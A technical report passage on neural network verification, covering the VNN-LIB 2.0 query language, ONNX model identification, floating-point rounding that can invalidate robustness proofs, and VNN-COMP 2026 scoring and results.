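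Hidden declarations are the exception, because they refer to a value inside the network by its ONNX name. They make it possible to ask about intermediate results. In the first section, the proof that y ≤ 1 used the fact that h1 and h2 are never both positive. If the ONNX file stores the two values together under the name "relu_out", a query can test this fact directly:

```
(declare-network distance
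  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[1] 0.0))
```

The verdict is unsat, even with no limits on the inputs. Roy and colleagues intend larger uses, such as reasoning about attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh one part of a text against another.

### Two runs or two networks

Monotonicity compares two runs of one network. In version 2.0, the developer declares the network twice and links the second declaration to the first with `equal-to`:

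```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

; Limits of 0 and 1 on all four inputs go here
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query is satisfiable if there are two inputs, X and U, such that every value in U is at least as large as its counterpart in X, but the output for U is lower than the output for X. The verdict is sat, and the counterexample from the previous section is written as X = (0, 1) and U = (1, 1).

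For a comparison of a network with its retrained version, the link is `isomorphic-to`, which means that the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights. The last three assertions then change. Both networks must receive the same input, and a violation is a difference of more than, say, 0.01 in either direction:

```
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.01)
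            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.01)))
```

Both links also work as checks on the files the user supplies. For `equal-to`, the two declarations must receive the same model file, not just one that computes the same function. For `isomorphic-to`, the structures must match. A solver can also use the links to determine when it can reuse bounds, which Roy and colleagues expect to save a great deal of time.

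A link may only point to a declaration that has no link of its own. The rule prevents circular references, and Roy and colleagues argue that it has no drawback, since a third copy can point to the first. That holds when all the links are of one kind, but a query that mixes kinds may have to leave one out. For example, checking whether retraining has made a network less monotonic takes two runs of the old network and two of the new one. If the second run of each network is linked as equal to the first, no link can connect the old network to the new one. The query still works without that link, but the solver has one less hint to use and the user has one less check.

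### Types that must match

Every number in a 2.0 query has a type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers or `int32` for integers. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and so must all the numbers in a sum or product. The type checker, a program that tests a query against these rules before any verification starts, would treat the following assertions like this:

| Assertion | Declaration | Result |
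|---|---|---|
| `(<= X[0] 0.5)` | X is `float32`, shape [2] | Accepted |
| `(<= X[0] 0.5)` | X is `int32`, shape [2] | Rejected, because 0.5 is not an integer |
| `(<= X[2] 1.0)` | X is `float32`, shape [2] | Rejected, because the only indexes are 0 and 1 |
| `(> Y[0] V[0])` | Y is `float32`, V is `float16` | Rejected, because the types differ |
| `(<= 0.0 1.0)` | None | Rejected, because no variable gives the numbers a type |

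The user's ONNX files also have to match the query's declarations. A query that declares `float32` inputs cannot be used with a model that takes 64-bit inputs. These checks do not catch errors of meaning, so a query with its lower and upper limits swapped passes the type checker even though no input can satisfy it.

Roy and colleagues mention comparing a network with a quantised version, which stores its numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The fourth row makes this difficult. An `isomorphic-to` link allows the two networks to have different types, but an assertion that compares their outputs is invalid if the types differ, because version 2.0 does not convert between types, even where the conversion would be exact. The developer can export the quantised network so that its inputs and outputs keep the original type. Otherwise the developer must declare everything `real`, and the solver may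 then ignore the rounding that the comparison is meant to examine.

### Network theories

The meaning of a query depends on ONNX, which keeps changing. VNN-LIB 1.0 dealt with this by listing the 21 ONNX operations it covered, and left residual and recurrent networks for later.

Roy and colleagues take a different route. They write down the minimum that any model format must supply before a VNN-LIB query can have a meaning, and call it a network theory. It consists of:

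- the number types that exist, and the set of values that each one contains;
- a way to represent arrays of numbers and whole models;
- rules for deciding which types and shapes a model's inputs, outputs and hidden values have;
- a rule for deciding whether two models have the same structure;
- the mathematical function by which a model computes each of its values;
- the meaning of comparison, addition, subtraction and multiplication for each type.

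All VNN-LIB rules refer to this list and never to ONNX directly. If a future ONNX release adds a new floating-point type, someone has to update the network theory for that release, but VNN-LIB and existing queries stay the same. The list would work equally well for another model format, such as PyTorch's.

The query does not name an ONNX version either. The solver reads it from the model file, which records the version of the operation set the model uses. If a query involves several models with different versions, the solver should stop with an error. This rule can hinder a developer who wants to compare an old network with one exported by newer software, and Roy and colleagues report discussions about relaxing it.

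A network theory is a list of definitions that must be supplied, and ONNX still lacks a formal definition of its operations. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore gives a query an exact meaning only relative to the function the model is assumed to compute.

### The meaning of a query as a formula

Let N be the network declarations in a query, A its assertions, and M the model files that the user supplies. The query then stands for this formula:

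∃X such that every assertion a in A is true, given the values that N, M and X determine

X is an assignment of values to all the declared inputs. To find out whether a particular X satisfies the query, one has to

1. give each input variable its value from X;
2. run each model on its inputs to get the values of the hidden and output variables;
3. put all these values into the assertions;
4. check that every assertion is true.

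In the worked example, the query is whether any numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 satisfy ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) > 1.

Under this definition, a counterexample needs to contain only inputs, because the models determine everything else. If the query has two copies of a network, the counterexample must contain inputs for both. The formula is either true or false, so the verdict "unknown" means only that the solver did not determine which.

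### The type "real"

Under a strict standard, the many solvers that reason about exact real numbers could not answer queries about `float32` networks. Roy and colleagues consider that as undesirable as ignoring the problem, and their compromise is the special type `real`. Anyone who writes a query with `real` allows the solver to reason about exact numbers and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. A query that uses `real` may not use any other type.

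The difference can change a verdict even for the small example network. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.000000001 and 1, and the property is y < 1, so the query is y ≥ 1. In exact arithmetic the distance is at most 0.999999999, and the verdict is unsat. A 32-bit program cannot store 0.999999999, because the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994. It rounds the result to 1, which violates the property, so the correct verdict with `float32` in place of `real` is sat.

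`real` is a second network theory built from the first. Its one number type contains all the real numbers, and it uses the same model files. A model fits a declaration if their shapes match, whatever number types the file contains. The theory also needs a function that interprets each model in exact arithmetic. The other rules of VNN-LIB are unchanged.

This is a considerable improvement on version 1.0, where a reader could not tell which arithmetic the author intended. But the permission appears only in the query, and the verdict is "unsat" either way, so anyone who quotes the result should quote the type with it. `float32` queries also need solvers that handle them properly. PyRAT is one candidate, since its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

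### What the Agda version guarantees

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, the proof assistant that the developers of Vehicle used for their car example. Agda accepts a definition only if it is complete and its parts fit together, so it would reject a rule for the meaning of queries that left out one kind of assertion. The Agda version therefore ensures that the syntax, type rules and semantics agree, and it rules out ambiguities that are hard to spot in prose.

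The Agda version does not yet prove anything about a particular verifier. People can now state in Agda that a solver or a query simplifier is correct and try to prove it, which was impossible with version 1.0, but each tool needs its own proof. Most tools will also read queries with the official C++ parser or its Python and Julia versions, which are separate programs from the Agda library. The Agda version doesn't fill the gap in ONNX either, since it takes the network theory as given.

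### Adoption in the 2026 competition

Much of the work on version 2.0 went into making it easy to upgrade. Daggitt reported in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) that the ready-made parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. To upgrade, a developer adds the parser, adapts the code that traverses the property, and supports a new command-line format. Daggitt also planned to send students to offer help.

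Older solvers can use the new files without supporting all of the new language. According to PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python*, the package can convert a query into the form that earlier competitions used. The package's version numbers don't match those of the language. Version 1.0 of the package reads VNN-LIB 2.0, and version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. Each solver can also list the features it supports through a standard command, and PyPI's *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists.

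All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. Four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0, with 50 instances each, or 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Tools fell back on the 1.0 file whenever they did not recognise something in the 2.0 file, so good results in the regular track do not show that a tool can read version 2.0. SobolBox, for example, is described as taking 1.0 files. Ladner and colleagues nonetheless call the new format widely adopted.

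The four benchmarks without a 1.0 version are a better test, because no fallback was possible. At most five of the thirteen tools had results on any of them:

| Benchmark | Tools with results | Instances solved by each |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 5 | α,β-CROWN 50, Vibecheck 49, PyRAT 49, n2v 39, NNV 19 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 4 | α,β-CROWN 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38, CORA 32 |
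| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 5 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV 50, CORA 47 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 2 | α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck 50 |

Only the first two benchmarks show that tools can prove properties of the new kinds. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 isomorphic properties and found counterexamples to the other four. In the last two benchmarks, every instance had a counterexample, which testing alone can find.

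The cruise control results also contain a contradiction. α,β-CROWN reported the property as proved in 34 of the 50 instances, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported it as violated in 17, so at least one instance was reported as both. None of the three tools lost points, which the 2026 rules allow if a counterexample meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001. Tools can therefore still disagree on cases this close to the limit, even when the property is written in an exact language.

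### What the language still cannot express

VNN-LIB's grammar makes some properties impossible to write. A query can only test whether suitable inputs exist, so it cannot combine "for every" with "there exists".

Conditions can use addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not division, sines or exponentials. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needs sines and cosines to check whether a network's predictions obey the laws of electricity. It therefore includes this calculation in the network itself, which is still necessary in version 2.0. As a result, a verifier has to handle a more complicated network than the one that makes the predictions.

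The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not" and no "if … then", so authors still have to negate their properties by hand. This can introduce the errors described above. Vehicle and similar tools do the negation automatically, which is a good reason to generate queries instead of writing them.

Another reason is that a query cannot define a value such as ε once and use it everywhere, or state a condition for all pixels together. Images in the VGGNet16 benchmark have 150,528 colour values each, so a query that lets all of them vary needs 301,056 separate limits. Numbers must also be plain decimals. The common perturbation size of 1/255 has no exact decimal form, so the author has to round it, and rounding down makes the input set slightly smaller than the one in the property.

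A query cannot express a time limit, a probability or a sequence of steps over time. The competition keeps its time limits outside the query. Demarchi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the format might need an extension to express properties over time for recurrent networks, which process their input step by step.

Roy and colleagues have received proposals for two further extensions. The first would add support for derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes. A developer could then require directly that a steering command never changes too sharply in response to a sensor reading, instead of comparing two copies of the network. The second is a standard format for proof certificates. Version 2.0 defines what an unsat verdict means, but solvers still have no common format for recording the proof behind it.

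## Identifying the model and the arithmetic it runs in

A VNN-LIB query is stored separately from the network, which is in an ONNX file, so the same query can get a different verdict with a different file. The same file can also give different outputs on two machines, because they may round differently or add numbers in a different order. To know what a proof covers, a reader needs to identify the file and the software and hardware that run it.

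### What an ONNX file holds

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph. Each node applies one operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, to arrays of numbers and passes the result to later nodes. For the distance network from the first section, the file could hold:

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Input and output | X, two 32-bit numbers; Y, one 32-bit number |
| Nodes | MatMul, then Relu, then MatMul |
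| Weights ("initializers") | a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the first MatMul, and a column of two ones for the second |
| Operator set | 13 |
| File format version | 8 |
| Producer | name and version of the program that exported the file |

The operator set is the versioned list that defines what names like "MatMul" mean. ONNX numbers it separately from the file format, the ONNX software release, and the developer's own versions of the model. According to ONNX's *API Reference*, software release 1.23.0 comes with operator set 28 and format version 14.

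The operator set matters most for verification, because an operator's meaning can change between versions of the set. For example, operator set 13 changed the default behavior of Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Given a 2 × 3 × 4 array, Softmax used to produce two lists of 12 probabilities, and it now produces six lists of 4.

Verifiers often support only older ONNX operator sets. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a network format that covers part of operator set 13, at a time when ONNX defined 193 operators. A developer with a newer model may have to convert it before verification, and the proof then applies to the converted file.

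The main file of an ONNX model does not always fix the weights. The specification allows large weights to be stored in a separate file, with an optional checksum. Without the checksum, someone can replace the weights without changing the main file or its hash. A model can also list a weight among its inputs, and the software may then let the caller substitute another value. A proof that treats this weight as a constant covers only one of the networks that could run.

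### Verifying the file that will run

Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX for verification. As *TorchLean* (2026) points out, most verifiers then interpret the operators outside the training framework. If the product runs the original PyTorch version, the proof covers only the exported copy, and nobody has checked whether the export changed the network.

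Deploying the ONNX file itself closes this gap, but that is not always possible because many small devices need the network as C code or in a chip maker's own format. The developer then needs separate evidence that the translation computes the same function. *TorchLean* also uses a conversion. A Python program turns the ONNX file and the query into a third format for the proof assistant Lean. The paper makes this step explicit so that readers know what they have to trust.

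Merging networks, the workaround for version 1.0 queries, produces a verified file that differs from the deployed one. To check that the distance network is monotonic, a developer has to build a file with four inputs, two copies of the weights and one output, the difference between the two copies' results. No product runs this file, so its hash matches nothing in the product, and the hash doesn't change when someone retrains the deployed network.

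The merge can also go wrong. If the developer mistakenly connects both copies to the same two inputs, the difference is always 0 and the verdict is unsat for every network, including the distance network, which is not monotonic. A developer who has to merge files should keep the merging script and the hashes of the originals, and compare the merged file's output with separate runs of the original on a few pairs of inputs.

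Version 2.0 queries avoid these problems, because the user supplies the deployed file for both declarations.

### The missing definition of ONNX's operators

ONNX has no formal semantics. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. If the developers of a verifier and the developers of the deployed software fill in those details differently, a property that the verifier correctly proves may not hold for the deployed software.

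The ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group, or SONNX, formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX precisely enough for safety-critical systems. Airbus and IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, lead the group, according to the institute's 2025 internship notice, *Proposition stage IRT*. Cordeiro and colleagues called the group "embryonic" in January 2025.

Jenn presented the group's first results in *SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference. *Dependable AI*, a news item from Critical Software, a member company, reports two papers accepted at 2026 conferences. The first specifies operators at two levels, their mathematical meaning and their implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the meaning. The second does something similar for whole graphs. The resulting reference implementation could serve as a standard for testing faster ones.

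The code published with the first paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers only some operators. Roy and colleagues report that as of 2026 the group has not announced a release date for the profile, so an assessor cannot yet ask for conformity with it.

A finished profile may still leave the arithmetic unspecified, because ONNX by design does not prescribe how software runs a graph. For example, the definition of MatMul specifies which products to add but not the order in which to add them.

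### The same numbers, a different sum

Unlike in exact arithmetic, the order of additions can change a computer's result, because the computer rounds after each step. For example, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers grows to 2 at 16,777,216 (2²⁴). The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

| Calculation, from left to right | Exact result | 32-bit result |
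|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 1 | 0 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network's output is this sum, and the property requires the output to be at least 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, as the VNN-LIB type `real` permits, proves the property, but a 32-bit program that adds the terms in the first order violates it. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

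The order of addition also changes the result for ordinary numbers, though by less. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A single neuron may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides such sums among many parallel units. The order then depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

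### Proofs that failed in the running program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave the first demonstration that such differences can invalidate a verifier's robustness proofs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small image classifiers. They ran each classifier with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, the main operation in image networks. For each test image, they

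1. darkened it until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust;
2. used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong label;
3. made tiny random changes to the result until the running network mislabelled it.

Testing 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations gave 320 cases, of which 82 succeeded. Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

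Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 offers no guarantee, partly because an adversary may be able to design a network that magnifies the numerical errors. Looser verifiers are somewhat less likely to give false proofs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could not prove any of the darkened digit images robust, so it gave no false proofs for them. But it did give a false proof for a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves.

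Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding in a verifier's own calculations is not enough to prevent errors of this kind. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where proofs are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where proofs are correct for every output the deployed program can produce. Some verifiers compute an interval for each sum, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The interval always contains the exact sum, but it may not contain the result of a program that adds in a different order.

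The sum in the table above is an example:

- If the verifier uses the second order, 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives the interval [1, 1]. A program that uses the first order outputs 0, which is outside the interval.
- If the verifier uses the first order, 16,777,216 + 1 gives [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and subtracting 16,777,216 gives [0, 2]. This interval contains the results of both programs.

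Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations and precision as the program. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can miss a possible output when the order is unknown or varies between runs. Sorting the numbers by size first does not prevent this. The researchers suspect, but do not prove, that finding the order with the most extreme result is intractable in general.

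They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on arithmetic precision or the order of additions. One classifier had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten configurations missed a change of behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of three that depended on order, so none of the verifiers was practically sound.

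These results matter most for networks from untrusted suppliers. The test does not show how often proofs fail for honestly trained networks. Szász and colleagues tried eight environments, and the hardest classifier did not misbehave in any of them.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked the robustness proofs of a formally verified tool that assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, the attack found no ordinary image within the standard ε that broke a proof. Murray then changed the weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered classifiers, the attack broke 24, 204 and 370 proofs, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of each classifier's total. Rounding therefore seems a small risk for normally trained 32-bit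 networks, but a tool that assumes exact arithmetic issues nearly the same proofs for the altered ones.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

Several verifiers account for the network's rounding in their proofs. Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly, both part of the ERAN family, as sound for floating-point execution, although both failed the tests by Szász and colleagues. Both findings can be right if the verifiers are sound only for a particular precision and order of additions.

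Other tools handle only small networks. FMIPVerify's published tests use images of 7 × 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into C and runs verifiers for ordinary programs on it, but these verifiers solve few of the instances in one benchmark, whose largest network has 170,000 weights. Murray says only that PyRAT protects its own calculations from rounding, not that it accounts for rounding in the deployed network.

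Murray's own method builds on a simple kind of proof that a small change to the input cannot change the label. Let m be the winning label's score minus another label's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast m can change, so moving the input by ε changes m by at most L·ε. If m is greater than L·ε for every other label, the winning label stays the same.

No such constant exists for the running program, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and subtracts an allowance for rounding:

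m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the lead that the program actually computes, E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in it, and E₂ is an upper bound on the rounding error at any other input within ε. Suppose L is 5, ε is 0.3, E₁ is 0.1, and E₂ is 0.2. A lead of 2.0 passes with 0.2 to spare. A lead of 1.7 passes the exact check but fails this one.

The allowances are calculated layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a known factor and adds some new error. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This limit holds for every order of additions, so it avoids the problem Szász and colleagues identified. For the three-number sum above, the limit is about 6 and the actual error is at most 1.

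The table shows the effect on certified accuracy:

| Network | Murray's method, exact arithmetic | 32-bit | 32-bit, with measurement | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
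| HIGGS-1024 (physics data) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | – | – |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On five of the six networks, accounting for rounding lowers the result by less than four percentage points. The "measurement" is an extra run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes smaller rounding allowances possible. CIFAR-10 loses 19 points without the measurement and 8 with it. Its loss is larger because its inputs are about 207 times as large as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The two networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

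The comparison with ERAN is uneven. Murray undercounted ERAN's rounding errors and gave it a smaller set of inputs to cover, which both help ERAN, but all six networks were trained to suit Lipschitz-based proofs, which helps Murray's method. That method is also fast, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop after a one-off calculation of 5 to 192 seconds.

The evaluation covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory does not yet cover activation functions that round or the special routines of many accelerator chips. The method proves nothing at 16 bits, where u is 2⁻¹¹. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n·u is then 1.5, so the error limit is larger than the sum itself. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that applies it.

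Quantisation, which restricts a network to a coarse grid of numbers, is another way to avoid rounding error. Jia and Rinard explain that if the grid steps are more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error. The network then gives the same output whatever the order of additions. However, developers must train or convert the network for such a grid, and in 2020 methods for doing this robustly were much less developed than those for ordinary networks.

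### What to record

Jia and Rinard suggest that sound verifiers state which implementations their results hold for. In practice, the record needs seven entries:

| Entry | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | SHA-256 of the ONNX file and of any separate weights file | Someone retrains the network and keeps quoting the old proof |
| Operator set | 13 | A tool gives an operator the meaning it has in another version, as with Softmax |
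| Runtime and version | ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, optimisation settings, batch size 1 | The order of additions changes; one test classifier had 0.11% accuracy on a GPU at batch size 1 and 98.11% at batch size 10 |
| Precision | `float32` in deployment, `real` in the query | Someone applies a proof for 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit deployment |
| Hardware | Exact processor or GPU model | Someone replays a result on a desktop computer, but the deployed chip rounds differently |
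| Preprocessing | Divide pixel values by 255 | The proof covers the wrong inputs |
| Quantisation | None, or 8-bit with the step sizes | The proof covers the original network, but the product runs the compressed one |

The runtime entry should record how the software treats extremely small numbers. Murray avoided TensorFlow because its 32-bit calculations replace such numbers with zero, which the standard rounding rules do not allow.

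Preprocessing needs its own entry because it often happens outside the ONNX file. A query might allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255, which makes sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. But if the network takes raw values from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1, so the proof covers only the original photograph.

Developers often quantise a network after verifying it. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so quantising to 8 bits usually changes the network far more than 32-bit rounding does. The developer can verify the quantised network directly or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's. The record should include the step sizes because two 8-bit versions of the same network can behave differently.

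## Choosing verifiers and comparing them on equal terms

Once the model and query are fixed, the user chooses a verifier. Verifiers differ widely in which networks they can read, and a public database now helps users find one that can handle their problem. The main evidence on how well verifiers perform comes from VNN-COMP, whose results on individual benchmarks are more useful than its overall ranking.

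### Finding a tool that can read the problem

VNN-LIB 2.0 standardises the command that starts a solver, so a script written for one conforming solver should work with another if little more than the program name is changed. Few solvers handle the whole language. According to Daggitt, the standard therefore also describes subsets that a solver may support, in the style of SMT-LIB. Solvers report their features through the standard's "supports" command.

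To fill the public solver database, according to its page on PyPI, a program installs each registered release once, runs this command, stores the answer and deletes the solver. Developers register a solver by submitting an installation script and a short description. They can see what the database will record before anyone accepts the submission. Users search the database with a tool called vnnfilter:

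```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

This search finds solvers that report support for polynomial arithmetic and convolution. It ignores anything the user leaves out, so a user whose network also contains Softmax has to add it, or the results may include tools that cannot read the network.

Such gaps are common. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Agate could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input. But the database contains only self-reported information about solvers, and does not cover their speed or the correctness of their answers.

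### How VNN-COMP 2026 ran the tools

In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a procedure that started in February and ended with the results on 24 July.

A benchmark is a set of related instances, and its proposer sets the time limit for each one. The limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which is why each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances has a limit of 116 seconds, for a total just under the cap. The organisers did not apply the cap to every benchmark; the limits total 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf. A tool that used the full time limit on every instance in the regular track would run for 132 hours.

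The tools' startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. The organisers measured these times on trivial networks and adjusted the time limits accordingly.

The teams chose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
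| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |

Each team supplied three scripts. One installs the tool and obtains any licences, one prepares an instance, and one runs the tool on a network file and a query file with a given time limit. The competition does not yet use the standard VNN-LIB command line, but the organisers aim to adopt it next year. Each run adds to a plain-text results file in CSV format. The organisers publish these files and the scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking.

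The participating teams also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in 2026. The other six had at least one vote each and formed the extended track, which had its own ranking.

The organisers have published the evaluation platform as open source, mainly to let developers test their tools without using the competition's cloud budget. Anyone can install it on their own server, where it runs the same steps inside a Docker container, a packaged software environment. A company could presumably also use it to compare verifiers on its own networks, if it writes up those networks as a benchmark. However, times from a different machine would not be comparable with the published ones.

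### How the scoring works

A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether sat or unsat, and loses 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" score zero. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16, assuming the organisers detect every error.

They then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. SoundnessBench, which has 60 instances, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples, shows the effect of a single error:

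| | Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53 | 59 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |
| Points | 530 | 590 − 150 = 440 |
| Benchmark score | 100 | 440 / 530 × 100 = 83.0 |

If α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" instead of making the error, it would have had 590 points and a score of 100, and Vibecheck's score would have been 89.8.

A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so errors there cannot reduce a verifier's score on other benchmarks, and further errors have no effect once the total reaches zero. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that the organisers counted as wrong. Its total was −3,270 points, so it received the same score as if it had not answered at all.

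Scaling also gives every benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. For the best tool, each of the 12 instances in cersyve, a benchmark on control systems, is worth 8.3 points, while each of the 1,080 in safeNLP is worth 0.09. Although safeNLP contains 32% of the regular instances, it contributes about 4% of the possible score.

### The 2026 results

The maximum score on the regular track was 2,400, or 100 for each benchmark.

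| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | GPU |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | GPU |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | GPU |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | GPU |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | GPU |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | GPU |
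| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | GPU |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | CPU |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | GPU |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | CPU |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | CPU |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | GPU |

α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois, scored 100 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also won the extended track with the maximum of 600 points.

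Vibecheck is more surprising because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines several known methods, such as bound propagation, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Their group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. The result shows that experts can now build a verifier close to the best without years of programming, though a newcomer might not do as well with the same agent, because Bak has worked on neural network verification for years.

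The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, are 65.4 points apart. Of those points, 38.9 come from the traffic sign recognition benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Both tools scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

All 94 of NeuralSAT's penalties came from safeNLP and SoundnessBench. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT. Agate finished last, but a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, so its rank is a poor guide to its method.

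For someone with a particular problem, the most similar benchmark is a better guide than the total:

| Type of problem | Benchmark | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with five inputs | ACAS Xu (186) | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT 186 |
| Text classifier on embeddings | safeNLP (1,080) | α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck 1,080, PyRAT 1,047 |
| Convolutional network on sensor data | Collins RUL (62) | Seven tools 62 |
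| Object detector | Yolo (72) | α,β-CROWN 66, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 |
| Network with sines and cosines | ml4acopf (69) | α,β-CROWN 68, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 |
| Network with 138 million parameters | VGGNet16 (18) | α,β-CROWN 18, Vibecheck 16, PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 |
| Network with two-valued weights | Traffic signs (45) | α,β-CROWN 36, Vibecheck 22, PyRAT 1 |

The total score can be misleading. Bright scored at least as high as NNV on all 11 benchmarks it entered, but finished two places lower because NNV also earned points on eight others. A user with an ordinary ReLU network should probably try Bright before NNV.

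### Benchmarks that a simple tool can solve

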